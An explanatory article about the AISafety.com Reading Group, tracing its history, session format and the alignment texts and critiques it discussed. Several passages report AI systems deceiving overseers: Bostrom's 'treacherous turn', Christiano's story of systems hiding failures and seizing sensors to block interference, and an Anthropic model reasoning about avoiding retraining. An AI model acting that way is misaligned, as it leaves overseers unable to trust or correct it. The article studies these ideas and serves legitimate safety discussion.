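# The AISafety.com Reading Group

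## What is the reading group, and how does a session work?

The AISafety.com Reading Group meets online to discuss one text about AI safety at a time. Søren Elverlin has run it from Denmark since about 2016. On a normal evening, he summarises the text with slides, then the group discusses it and chooses what to read next. The recorded summary goes on YouTube. Newcomers are welcome and can take part without having done the reading. By autumn 2025, the group had reached session 328.

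Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes AI safety as "the field focused on reducing risks from artificial intelligence". Those risks could be as limited as a faulty medical device, but the people who founded groups like this one worry mostly about harm on the scale of human extinction. Alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A highly capable system can still be badly aligned, and use its abilities to do something nobody wanted.

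The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes narrow AI, which performs one kind of task such as recognising faces or driving a car, from general AI, which would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. "Superintelligence" means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

### Why start a reading group in 2016?

According to the AISafety.com page *About us*, in 2014 Elverlin read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "set out to verify whether AI risk was real". In 2016 he founded AI Safety Danmark, a discussion group for people in Denmark who want to reduce existential risk from AI. His doubts may also be linked to the reading group, since reading the main texts with others is a fairly direct way to test such a claim, but this is an inference.

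There was also suddenly more to read. According to Timelines Wiki, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking took up the topic the same year. OpenAI started in 2015. In 2016 the technical paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened, and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, made AI safety one of its focus areas. The AI Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum, two services that later helped outsiders keep up, didn't start until 2018. Someone in Denmark in 2016 could find the papers easily enough, but probably had more trouble finding people to discuss them with.

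An earlier online group, the *Superintelligence reading group*, offered a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations in the field, announced it in 2014. Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, ran it on LessWrong, a public discussion site where much writing on AI safety appears. Every Monday from 15 September 2014, she posted a summary of about half a chapter, with notes and questions, which readers discussed only in the comments. There were 29 instalments, so on a strict weekly schedule the last one fell at the end of March 2015. The group had finished by the time Elverlin founded AI Safety Danmark, but others could still use its reading guide and long archive of comments.

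### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Elverlin's early group, which met on Skype, read *Superintelligence* using MIRI's reader's guide to the book. In a comment under *Meetup : Superintellignce chapter 2*, an announcement for a local meetup, he linked to the guide and wrote that the group had followed its "Ambitious" plan and liked it.

Bostrom opens with a fable, retold by DataEthics.eu, about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg to raise a helper before any of them has learned how to tame an owl. He makes a parallel argument about machines, which may come to match people in general intelligence, perhaps through AI research or through scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. On the AI path, as SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* outlines it, a "seed AI" able to improve its own design builds a smarter successor, which builds a smarter one in turn, leading to an intelligence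 explosion. If the explosion is fast, the first project to reach it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control what happens afterwards. How the system uses that lead depends on its goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very clever machine need not have goals that people would approve of. He also argues that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and gather resources (instrumental convergence), so even a trivial goal can bring it into conflict with people. Good behaviour in testing would not prove much, because a weak system with bad goals would do best to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. He concludes that people have to solve the problem of control beforehand, by limiting what the system can do or by giving it the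 right goals. Much of the rest of the book is about how hard it is to put human values into a machine.

The argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Much depends on how quickly machines improve. If they improve slowly and many projects keep pace with one another, people have time to notice and correct a badly aligned system, and no single system gains a decisive lead. The orthogonality thesis could then be true without leading to catastrophe. Timing also matters, and the book relies on surveys of experts to estimate it. Their median estimate, according to SuperSummary, was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

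The group seems to have settled on its way of working during this book. Elverlin praised the guide's advice to split chapter 9, on control, in two. MIRI had likewise given separate weeks to limiting a system's capabilities and to choosing its motivations. From chapter 7 on, Elverlin prepared slides for a 30-minute summary, and the group kept that format. *Superintelligence 8* notes that the guide's eighth section corresponds to chapter 6, and the sections after it cover orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The slides therefore began about where Bostrom turns from what a superintelligence could do to what it would want.

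### From Skype to Gathertown

No announcement of the first session has turned up, so its date has to be inferred. The earliest dated record is from late January 2017, when Elverlin invited LessWrong readers to what he described as a weekly AI safety reading group. The next meeting, on Wednesday 1 February, was to cover Kaj Sotala's "How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?", a paper on the question of speed, which is very important to Bostrom's case. The invitation linked to a list of earlier readings on the Danish site airca.dk, where Elverlin also kept his slides.

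Since the group had moved on to articles by then, it had most likely read *Superintelligence* in 2016. The book has fifteen chapters. If chapter 9 took two weekly meetings and the others took one each, the group spent sixteen weeks on the book and first met in mid-October 2016 or earlier. This bound is rough, and it doesn't hold if the group read articles alongside the chapters.

Later in 2017 Elverlin bought the AISafety.com domain, which would give the group its name, and the list of readings eventually moved there. The website has been a directory of AI safety resources since 2024. AI Safety Danmark was also active outside the reading group. In November 2018 it, the Danish parliament's committee on education and research, the SIRI Commission and the engineers' association Ingeniørforeningen invited people to *Ansvarlige algoritmer* (2018), a morning meeting about research on artificial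 intelligence and its regulation, held at Christiansborg, the seat of parliament.

The reading group was still meeting on Skype when Elverlin posted a standing invitation on LessWrong titled "AI Safety Reading Group". The post probably dates from August 2019, since it mentions a guest talk on "Wednesday the 14th" about a research agenda from that summer. It lists the meeting time as Wednesdays at 18:45 UTC. In February 2017 the group met at 19:45 UTC, but both times are 20:45 in Copenhagen, because Denmark is one hour ahead of UTC in winter and two in summer. Meetings still started at 20:45 Copenhagen time in 2025. This suits Europeans with jobs and small children but few other people, since it is usually 14:45 in New York and well before dawn in Tokyo.

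The group's meeting day and frequency have changed. When a reader asked under the same LessWrong post whether the group was still running, Elverlin replied that it was, "though at a bi-weekly schedule", and that it would discuss a story by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on 8 July. Christiano published the story in 2021, when 8 July fell on a Thursday. The announcements from autumn 2025 also give Thursday as the meeting day.

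By then the group had moved from Skype to EA Gathertown, a virtual meeting space for people in the effective altruism movement, and it did most of its organising on the chat platform Discord. The exact date of the move is unclear. An older event page on the EA Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, still directs people to Elverlin's Skype name. Session 327 discussed Nina Panickssery's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a conclusion even grimmer than Bostrom's. Session 328 covered the book's fourth chapter.

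Sources disagree about how often the group now meets. Elverlin wrote in the announcement *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* that it meets every Thursday, but AISafety.com's own directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, lists it as fortnightly. Between October 2016 and autumn 2025, weekly meetings without a break would have brought the group to about session 470, and fortnightly meetings to about session 235. Reaching session 328 in that time required about 36 sessions a year, or one every ten days (every eleven if the group started in January 2016). If the group had met weekly for its first three and a half years and fortnightly after that, it would have reached almost exactly 328 sessions, and this pattern fits the invitations of 2017 and 2019 and the reply of 2021. "Every Thursday" may therefore refer to the day set aside for meetings rather than how often people actually met,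 though weekly meetings with long breaks would give the same total.

Session 328 is the latest documented session. No numbered session from 2026 has been found. Elverlin has continued to advertise conferences and meetups in Denmark on LessWrong, but his most recent posts there include no reading group session. This is only weak evidence that the group has stopped, because it coordinates mainly on Discord. The directory lists the group as active, but the entry is undated.

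### One session, step by step

The evening begins with small talk and what Elverlin, translating from Danish, calls a presentation round, where people introduce themselves. Anyone can join the meeting from a link, so the regulars learn from the introductions who is new and how much they are likely to know.

The host then summarises the text. Elverlin estimated that this took 30 minutes for the chapters of *Superintelligence*, but gave roughly 20 minutes on the older EA Forum page and about half an hour in 2025. In 2017 he put slides online before each meeting and told prospective members that they could come without having read the article, because he would present it. MIRI had similarly told people in 2014 that they could rely on Grace's written summaries if they had no time for the book.

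The format is much more work for the host. A half-hour talk on a new text every ten days, for nine years, is a heavy load for one person, and the group depends on him. Presenting also gives him some influence over the discussion, since anyone who has skipped the reading knows the text only through his summary. A fair summary matters most when the host disagrees with the author. For session 328, Elverlin and Petr Kašpárek, who had written a long critique of the chapter, gave the opening presentation together after putting, in Elverlin's words, "quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other". Sometimes a guest, often the text's author, presents instead.

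After the summary, the group discusses the article and then whatever else it brings up. Elverlin's descriptions include no set questions or time limit. At the end, the group decides what to read for the next meeting. Choosing one text at a time lets the group respond to something published the week before, but the readings don't progress steadily from easy to hard. A syllabus would fix the order months ahead, as the plan for *Superintelligence* did. The summary helps newcomers, who may arrive on an evening devoted to a review of a book they have not read.

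After the session, the host's presentation goes on YouTube. Both the older EA Forum page and the 2025 announcements mention uploading only this part, so the general discussion is normally not published. Guest sessions seem to have been a partial exception. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler asked Elverlin not to upload a recording of his session, which suggests that recordings of guests usually went online.

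The group thus has two audiences, and AISafety.com lists it both among communities and under *Media channels*, next to YouTube channels with animated explainers. People who attend can argue about the text with others and help choose the next one. The channel gives viewers a library of spoken summaries that they can search by title, but it leaves out the discussion. This probably makes it easier for a beginner to ask a basic question or for a regular to try out a half-formed objection. It also means outsiders can learn what the group has read, and how Elverlin understood it, far more easily than what the other members thought.

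## What has the group read, and who has come to speak?

The group has read popular books, academic papers, research agendas and blog posts. Elverlin kept a full list on AISafety.com, but no copy has turned up, which leaves nine texts that he named in announcements and comments. Two are whole books, *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and another is a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kaj Sotala's paper on the speed of AI development came out in an academic journal, and Eric Drexler's work on AI services is a book-length technical report. The other four first appeared online: a research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, a story by Paul Christiano, a critique of *Superintelligence* that Elverlin says the group discussed over two sessions, and Nina Panickssery's book review, the topic of *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*.

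Apart from the chapters of *Superintelligence*, these texts account for only nine of 328 sessions, so counting them by kind or year would mean very little. Elverlin's 2019 invitation promised both new and old articles, while *Media channels*, updated in March 2026, describes the texts as recent. Several of the nine were certainly recent when the group covered them. Armstrong's agenda was two months old when he presented it, and Christiano's story had been out for three months.

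The texts by Sotala, Armstrong and Christiano each take up a part of Bostrom's argument that a reader might doubt.

### Sotala on the speed of progress

On 1 February 2017 the group discussed "How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?" by Sotala, a Finnish AI safety researcher. The journal *Physica Scripta* published it later that year, so the group presumably read a draft. Sotala wanted to know whether anything in the study of intelligence rules out the very fast rise in AI capability that Bostrom feared. He asked how much more capable than people an AI could become, and how easily.

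He looked for answers in research on human experts. The psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed fire commanders about decisions under pressure, found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of one plausible action and imagined carrying it out to see if it would work. Chess masters similarly notice good moves at a glance and then check them. On this account, expertise consists largely of pattern recognition and mental simulation, which people develop through years of practice with feedback.

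Sotala then considered how a machine could do better at each. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually have only about three moving parts and six steps, probably because working memory can't hold more. A computer has no such limit, and could follow more variables over a longer chain of events. It could also learn patterns from far more examples than one person meets in a career.

None of this would help much if the world were too unpredictable for extra intelligence to matter. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts got close to chance about five years ahead. But in his later forecasting tournaments he also found "superforecasters", volunteers who did much better than other participants and improved further when they worked in teams. So most people, at least, are still some way from the limit of what anyone can predict. Sotala concluded that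 prediction has limits but AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He found no good lower bound on how long this would take, and thought even a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible.

Sotala showed only that the psychology of expertise doesn't rule out a fast rise, not that one is likely. Practice with feedback also takes time when the feedback comes from the physical world. To become an expert in cell biology, a machine may still have to wait for cells to grow, however quickly it thinks.

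In October 2017, eight months after the session, DeepMind described an example of very fast learning. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear result. Later forecasts of a fast rise in AI capability, such as *AI 2027* (2025), rely less on the psychology of experts. They extrapolate trends in computing power and estimate how much AI research the machines could do themselves.

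### Armstrong on what people want

Bostrom's other large problem is how to give a machine the right goals. On Wednesday 14 August 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented his answer to the group, "Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function". A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better outcomes, so that a machine can choose between actions by comparing the numbers.

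Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want. Suppose a person has a reward function R, which captures what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). A perfectly rational person who wants R behaves exactly like a perfectly irrational one who wants the opposite, −R, and always picks the worst means of getting it. The same behaviour also fits someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since these absurd explanations can be as simple as the sensible one. The observer also has to assume something about how people's wants relate to their behaviour.

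Armstrong based his assumption on how people think. They often imagine two situations that differ in a few respects and judge one to be better. For example, someone might picture tomorrow morning with and without a hangover, and prefer the morning without one. Armstrong calls such a judgement a partial preference because it covers only a few features of the world. The first part of his agenda is to identify these judgements and work out which features of the real world they refer to.

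The second part combines the partial preferences by putting them on a common scale, extending them to situations the person never considered, and adding them up with weights that reflect how strongly the person holds them. Two conflicting preferences can both be included, and their weights decide the balance. People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away, which is a reason to give the craving less weight. Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately, since people care about what kind of person they are as well as what happens around them.

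The third part deals with practice. Nobody can read partial preferences directly from a brain, so a machine would have to estimate them from what people say, do and regret. Armstrong considers each of these good evidence in some circumstances and misleading in others. In the last part he lists what the agenda leaves out.

The method involves many choices, such as how to set the weights and in what order to combine things, and Armstrong accepted that different choices would produce different utility functions for the same person. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's AI alignment podcast about the agenda, he and the host, Lucas Perry, discussed why it isn't meant as a philosophical ideal, whether anyone could check the result, and "Mahatma Armstrong", his older thought experiment in which he improves his own values step by step. Each version of him approves of the next, slightly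 more altruistic one, but the last has values that the original would find alien. This is why Armstrong distrusts proposals that rely on what people would want after long idealised reflection, and aims for an adequate summary of the preferences they already have. If the summary leaves out something that people value, a powerful system may sacrifice it for a small gain elsewhere.

The agenda is still mostly a sketch. Armstrong later co-founded a company, Aligned AI, and worked on how a system should extend its goals to situations unlike those in its training. Most AI developers use a simpler method. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict the choice, without any theory of the preferences behind it.

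Less than five months after Armstrong's talk, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered the group's questions about *Human Compatible*. Elverlin's *Q&A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group* gives the date only as Wednesday the 8th, but the book came out in October 2019 and the time is given in Pacific winter time, so the session was probably on 8 January 2020. Russell puts more trust in behaviour than Armstrong does. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Russell discusses human irrationality at length in the book and knows that the machine would need a model of how people make mistakes, but Armstrong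 and Mindermann's proof implies that it couldn't learn that model from behaviour alone. No account of the session records whether anyone raised this with him.

### Christiano's story of a gradual failure

The group discussed Paul Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" on 8 July 2021, if the date inferred from Elverlin's undated reply is right. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Outer alignment fails when designers train a system towards the wrong target, and inner alignment fails when the target is fine but the system learns to pursue something else. Christiano assumes for the story that inner alignment turns out to be a fairly small problem.

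The story begins with a boom in which machine learning systems run factories and warehouses, design robots, manage investments and help plan military defence. They also design better machine learning systems. For a while people can follow what is happening, and most of it is good.

Then the work becomes too complicated for people to judge. An engineer can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another, and an investor can't assess a forecast that an automated adviser relies on. So people judge the systems by whether products sell, savings grow and cities stay safe in simulated wars, and they train the systems to produce these results.

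This leads to early failures, such as an automated adviser putting its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks like an excellent investment until the client tries to withdraw the money. People respond sensibly by looking at results over longer periods, adding more sensors and using other AI systems to inspect the first ones. But each correction deals only with failures that somebody eventually noticed. Training can't distinguish a system that serves its users from one that makes sure nobody ever sees a problem, because both would get the highest scores. The inspecting systems have the same weakness, because people judge them by results too.

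Some people in the story understand the danger, but stopping is difficult because a country that held back would soon fall behind its rivals, and the latest corrections always seem to be working. Eventually the systems are capable enough to take control of the sensors and records and to keep people from interfering. By then people have lost control of the world, though everything they can still measure looks fine.

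The story is a useful companion to *Superintelligence* because it doesn't depend on a single system suddenly leaping ahead. People use the years that slow progress gives them to notice and fix mistakes, but the fixes make the remaining problems harder to see. Christiano said that alignment is harder and society copes better in the story than he expected, so he didn't offer it as his most likely future. A critic could reply that systems trained on many honest examples may learn to be honest. Both honest and dishonest behaviour fit the training data in the story, and Christiano has to assume that the systems learn the dishonest kind.

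Later in 2021 he and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center turned the problem at the end of the story into a research question, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture, the camera still shows a diamond, but the AI may know about the swap. They asked how to train the AI to report what it knows when people can check only the camera image.

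### The guests

Christiano had also been a guest at one of the group's online meetings by August 2019, when Elverlin named nine previous guests. He was then best known for helping to develop ways to train AI systems on human judgements, and for proposing that people supervise very capable systems with the help of other AI systems. Rohin Shah, another of the nine, was a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote much of the Alignment Newsletter. His *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* was a special issue of the newsletter, and Elverlin linked to the newsletter's coverage of the book when he announced Russell's visit. Shah had also worked on how a machine could learn a person's biases along with their goals, which was the topic of his episode of Daniel Filan's podcast *AXRP*. This is the problem of the unknown planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

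Three guests worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both at MIRI, had written "Embedded Agency", a series on why the usual theories of rational choice fail for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Garrabrant was also lead author on a paper about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Vanessa Kosoy, who appears on the 2019 list under an earlier first name, had a research programme to base alignment on learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can reliably achieve. She later helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully.

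Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was one of the best-known critics of the idea that a single AI project could suddenly overtake the world. He and Yudkowsky were the main writers on the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2006, according to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, and they debated this idea at length. Drexler also doubted the usual picture, and expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic than either. In his 2024 book *AI*, he argues that people can't fully explain, predict or control advanced AI.

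Matthijs Maas was the only guest who worked mainly on law and policy. He was writing a doctorate on AI governance at the University of Copenhagen and had studied what governments could learn about military AI from the history of nuclear arms control.

### What the choice of texts favours

The nine documented texts are arguments, proposals and one piece of fiction, and none is mainly a report of experiments on AI systems. Most concern machines much more capable than any that existed when the group read the texts. None covers law, regulation or present-day harms such as biased algorithms, although AI Safety Danmark helped arrange a public meeting on some of these topics in 2018. Opponents of the main argument are fairly well represented, with Fods12 and Panickssery among the authors and Hanson and Drexler among the guests.

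This pattern may partly reflect which records survive, because Elverlin was more likely to advertise a famous guest or a much-discussed book than an ordinary evening on a technical paper. Only two titles from 2023 to 2026 are known, both for sessions on the same book, which is too few to show whether the group has since turned to experiments. Chapter 4, the main reading in *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, is about why training an AI may not give it the goals its makers wanted. Elverlin has also recommended his presentation number 293 to an EA Forum user. Its number suggests a date around 2024, but he didn't give its title.

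Another Danish group, the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings*, has a more experimental selection. Its schedule for early 2026 includes "Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences", a study of how extra training on one topic changes the internal workings of a language model. The group meets on Mondays at 14:00, and a different person presents each time. Someone who works with language models can explain such a paper to colleagues fairly quickly. Elverlin has half an hour and an audience that may include complete newcomers, so an essay or book chapter is probably an easier choice.

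Elverlin's own opinions could also play a part. In a comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that people don't need the results of tests such as Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure how well AI systems do at hacking and AI research, to decide how to respond to AI. But the group chooses its texts together, and experimental work on AI safety includes much more than capability tests.

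## How does the group argue with the authors it reads?

When Elverlin disagrees with a text, he either questions the author at a meeting or records a reply and posts a link where the author is likely to see it. Eric Drexler came to a meeting in person in 2019. Elverlin recorded replies to James Fodor, who had criticised *Superintelligence*, and Nina Panickssery, who had criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and a critic prepared the presentation for session 328 together.

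### Drexler and AI as a set of services

Drexler set out his view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019. Bostrom wrote mostly about a single agent that pursues its own goals, whereas Drexler starts from how people develop AI. Engineers build systems for particular jobs, such as translating a document or finding a tumour in a scan, and each system does its job with limited time and computing power. Developing AI is itself a collection of such jobs, including proposing a design, preparing data and testing the result. As developers automate more of them, progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. Eventually there would be a service for nearly every task, including creating new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services.

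If Drexler is right, people could have very capable AI without handing control to an agent. They could ask several systems for competing plans, use others to look for flaws, and then choose. He accepted that somebody could still build a general agent with long-term goals, and that people could misuse the services. But he thought people would have little need for such an agent, and that powerful services would help them deal with one.

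The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had argued in 2016 that this kind of arrangement wouldn't last. A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an agent AI acts by itself. A trading system that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't wait. Gwern also thought that agents would learn better, because a system that can choose its actions can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. Companies that started with Drexler's services would be under pressure to turn them into agents.

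Elverlin put this argument to Drexler. He had prepared slides with most of the questions, but the group ran out of time for the last few. Drexler had asked him not to upload a recording, so readers who missed the session had only the slides. One of them commented under AI Safety Reading Group to ask why Drexler objected and to suggest a transcript that Drexler could edit before publication. No explanation or transcript followed, but an attendee wrote down two of the answers from memory, and these few paragraphs are the main public record.

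According to the attendee, Elverlin treated the difference between tools and agents as the difference between distributed and centralised processing. Drexler said the two were not the same, then discussed centralisation, which he thought unimportant. He said that even inside one neural network, different processes become active for different tasks, and he was happy to call these services. Processes in the human brain overlap more, which he considered a design flaw. The attendee thought there had been "some mutual misunderstanding" and that the discussion hadn't dealt with tools and agents at all.

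The other answer was about whether AI could keep improving without theoretical breakthroughs. Drexler expected systems to get better at particular tasks. He said a system good at counting leaves would not be good at navigating a Mars rover, even if the same learning algorithm had produced systems for both tasks. The attendee couldn't identify any "crisp arguments" for this.

Gwern's question seems to have gone unanswered, though this rests on one person's memory. It was a difficult question for Drexler, because calling the parts of a large system "services" doesn't settle whether the whole system pursues a goal. The leaf-counting example is also less convincing now. A single large language model can do many unrelated tasks, and companies increasingly let such models take actions as well as answer questions, much as Gwern predicted. But people mostly give these models a task and expect them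 to stop when it is done, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to Bostrom's.

### Fodor on the meaning of "intelligence"

In December 2018 an EA Forum user called Fods12 posted a five-part critique of *Superintelligence*. The forum's page for the series, *Critique of Superintelligence*, gives his name as James Fodor. He agreed with Bostrom that people will quite likely develop superhuman AI, even if it takes a century. His main complaint, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, was that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them as his argument requires. The word can mean the whole range of human mental abilities, a single quantity like IQ, or skill at prediction and planning.

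Bostrom's intelligence explosion depends on the single quantity. Call it I, and suppose that an AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its current intelligence:

dI/dt = cI

If the constant c is positive, I grows exponentially. But Fodor argued that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no I to put into the equation. Being good at chess doesn't make someone good at designing chess programs, and getting better at AI design might require many different improvements in the right balance.

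One forum reader replied that separate abilities could reinforce one another. Suppose an AI has skill x at writing software and skill y at designing chips, and each skill helps only with the other, so that dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx, with a and b positive. Both skills end up growing exponentially at the rate √(ab). Fodor accepted that this kind of growth was possible, but answered that Bostrom hadn't argued for it and that abilities might also interfere with each other. The reader is right that an explosion doesn't require a single quantity. Whether real abilities help each other enough is an empirical question that can't be settled from the equations or Bostrom's wording.

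Fodor made a similar objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He found it plausible that a system could have an absurd goal if it was only good at prediction and planning. But he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent with the full range of human abilities, including thinking about moral dilemmas and examining its own goals, would still want nothing except paperclips. In his rough ratings, each of Bostrom's claims is likely only under a different definition of intelligence: a quick takeoff if intelligence is a single quantity, absurd goals if it is planning skill, and the full set of "superpowers" that Bostrom describes, such as hacking and social manipulation, if it covers everything people can do.

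Several readers answered that someone can reason well about ethics without caring about the conclusion. One imagined a paperclip maximiser that answers moral questions by simulating clever people, reports what they say and carries on making paperclips. Fodor replied that the simulated people would be separate agents, whose goals might conflict with those of the machine running them. He also conceded that a reflective AI might still end up with goals opposed to human values, provided those goals weren't as narrow as making paperclips. That concession matters more than the dispute about paperclips, because a machine with rich and well-considered goals could be just as dangerous to people in its way.

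In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor thought that Bostrom's arguments for a takeoff within days or hours were mostly circular. For example, Bostrom suggested that an AI might suddenly become much more capable by moving to much larger hardware. Fodor answered that developers of a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. He also expected that even a very clever machine would need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover.

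A reader countered with a scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI orders proteins by post that assemble themselves into tiny machines. Fodor said that a parcel of protein was too little to defeat an army. The reader then proposed machines that double in number every 100 seconds and collect enough uranium from the sea for a million missiles. Another reader calculated that one bomb would need the uranium from about 18 cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million bombs more water than the Mediterranean holds. That reader's own figures actually give just under 2 cubic kilometres per bomb, so a million bombs would need about half the Mediterranean. People would presumably still notice extraction on that scale. The first reader dropped the uranium scenario but kept the conclusion, arguing that a superintelligence could use engineered viruses or something nobody had thought of. It is hard to see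 what evidence could count against that last possibility, which both strengthens and weakens the argument.

Elverlin told Fodor that he had raised "many interesting points" and that it had been worthwhile to answer the critique paragraph by paragraph. He linked to recordings of the two sessions. No transcript has turned up, so it isn't documented which objections he accepted. He probably rejected the one about the orthogonality thesis, because he used that thesis in another forum comment to dismiss part of a fictional AI scenario. Fodor answered several other readers at length, but no reply to Elverlin appears under the post.

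### Panickssery on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Seven years later the group again discussed criticism of a book about superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. In session 327, the group discussed why Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, doubts this. She thinks the risk is real but much smaller than they claim. In a comment under *A review of Nina Panickssery's review of Scott Alexander's*, she wrote that people who share their outlook rely too much on analogies and simplified models of agents, and too little on evidence from modern machine learning.

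Panickssery's main criticism in *Book review* is that the authors show something is possible and then treat it as nearly certain. They point out that people correctly predicted aeroplanes and Moon rockets from the laws of physics. She calls this a selection effect, since it leaves out the possible inventions that nobody built. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained to her that the authors meant inventions that look feasible and that people have strong reasons to keep working on. She thought this made the argument more plausible, though still hard to evaluate.

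She also questioned the step from general ability to a single goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained on many difficult tasks will learn to pursue success stubbornly, because wanting to succeed helps it succeed. Panickssery agreed that training produces increasingly general solutions, but she saw no reason why the separate habits of pursuing a goal should merge into one goal that the system follows everywhere. A language model writes a poem when asked, but doesn't look for opportunities to write more. If a single goal did emerge, she thought it would probably be something like following instructions, since nearly all the training tasks have that in common.

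The authors cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model reasoned about how to avoid being retrained. Panickssery pointed out that the researchers had first trained the model to be harmless and then told it that they would train it to be harmful. The model was defending a goal its developers had chosen rather than a strange one that had appeared on its own. This is a good answer to the claim that training produces alien goals, but it is less reassuring about correcting models, because a model that protects good goals from its developers might also protect slightly wrong ones.

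Panickssery and Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps disagree most about how bad a slightly wrong goal would be. Panickssery understood their supplementary material to say that even a small error would be disastrous. She replied that this is true only of a system that pursues its goal with perfect consistency and regardless of the consequences, and that current models behave nothing like that. But Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about much more capable systems, and current models can provide only indirect evidence about those. She also expected progress to be gradual enough for people to use AI in safety research, while Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop before it reaches that point.

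A commenter under the review, evidently Elverlin, wrote that the group generally considered it "one of the best object-level responses" to the book, meaning one that deals with the arguments themselves. This praise carries some weight because the group's host largely agrees with the book. Elverlin had also recorded a video response, which contains his objections, and asked Panickssery what she thought of his points.

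### Kašpárek and the fourth chapter

In session 328, the group looked more closely at Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", whose main argument is an analogy with evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises it by saying that evolution selected people purely for reproductive fitness, yet they are happy to use condoms. Natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex and sweet food, since those desires usually led to more surviving children, but it didn't give them a desire to spread their genes. Once people had contraception, they could satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

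Training could go wrong in the same way. Developers use gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers inside a network, each intended to improve its score. As in Christiano's story, a system could behave well during training but have the wrong goal, which would show only when it had options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't assume that a system trained to be helpful will have helping as its goal.

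*AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* links to an online document containing Kašpárek's critique of the chapter. One version of the announcement lists the topic as a point-by-point discussion of the chapter, with the critique as extra reading, while a second version lists the critique as the topic. Neither version includes his objections, and no summary of the discussion has been found. Other writers have criticised the same argument in detail.

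One common objection is that developers have more control than evolution did. Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks humans would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour seen today. The method might still fail, but perhaps only far beyond current human abilities. This would give developers much more time than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

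*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another forum post, argues that evolution selects genomes, each of which then has to grow a new brain, while developers adjust the artificial "brain" directly. It may be impossible to write a genome that reliably makes adults care about something as abstract as spreading their genes, so evolution's failure is weak evidence that training will fail too. Panickssery had also complained that the authors apply the analogy at the wrong level, since evolution works on genes, not individual people.

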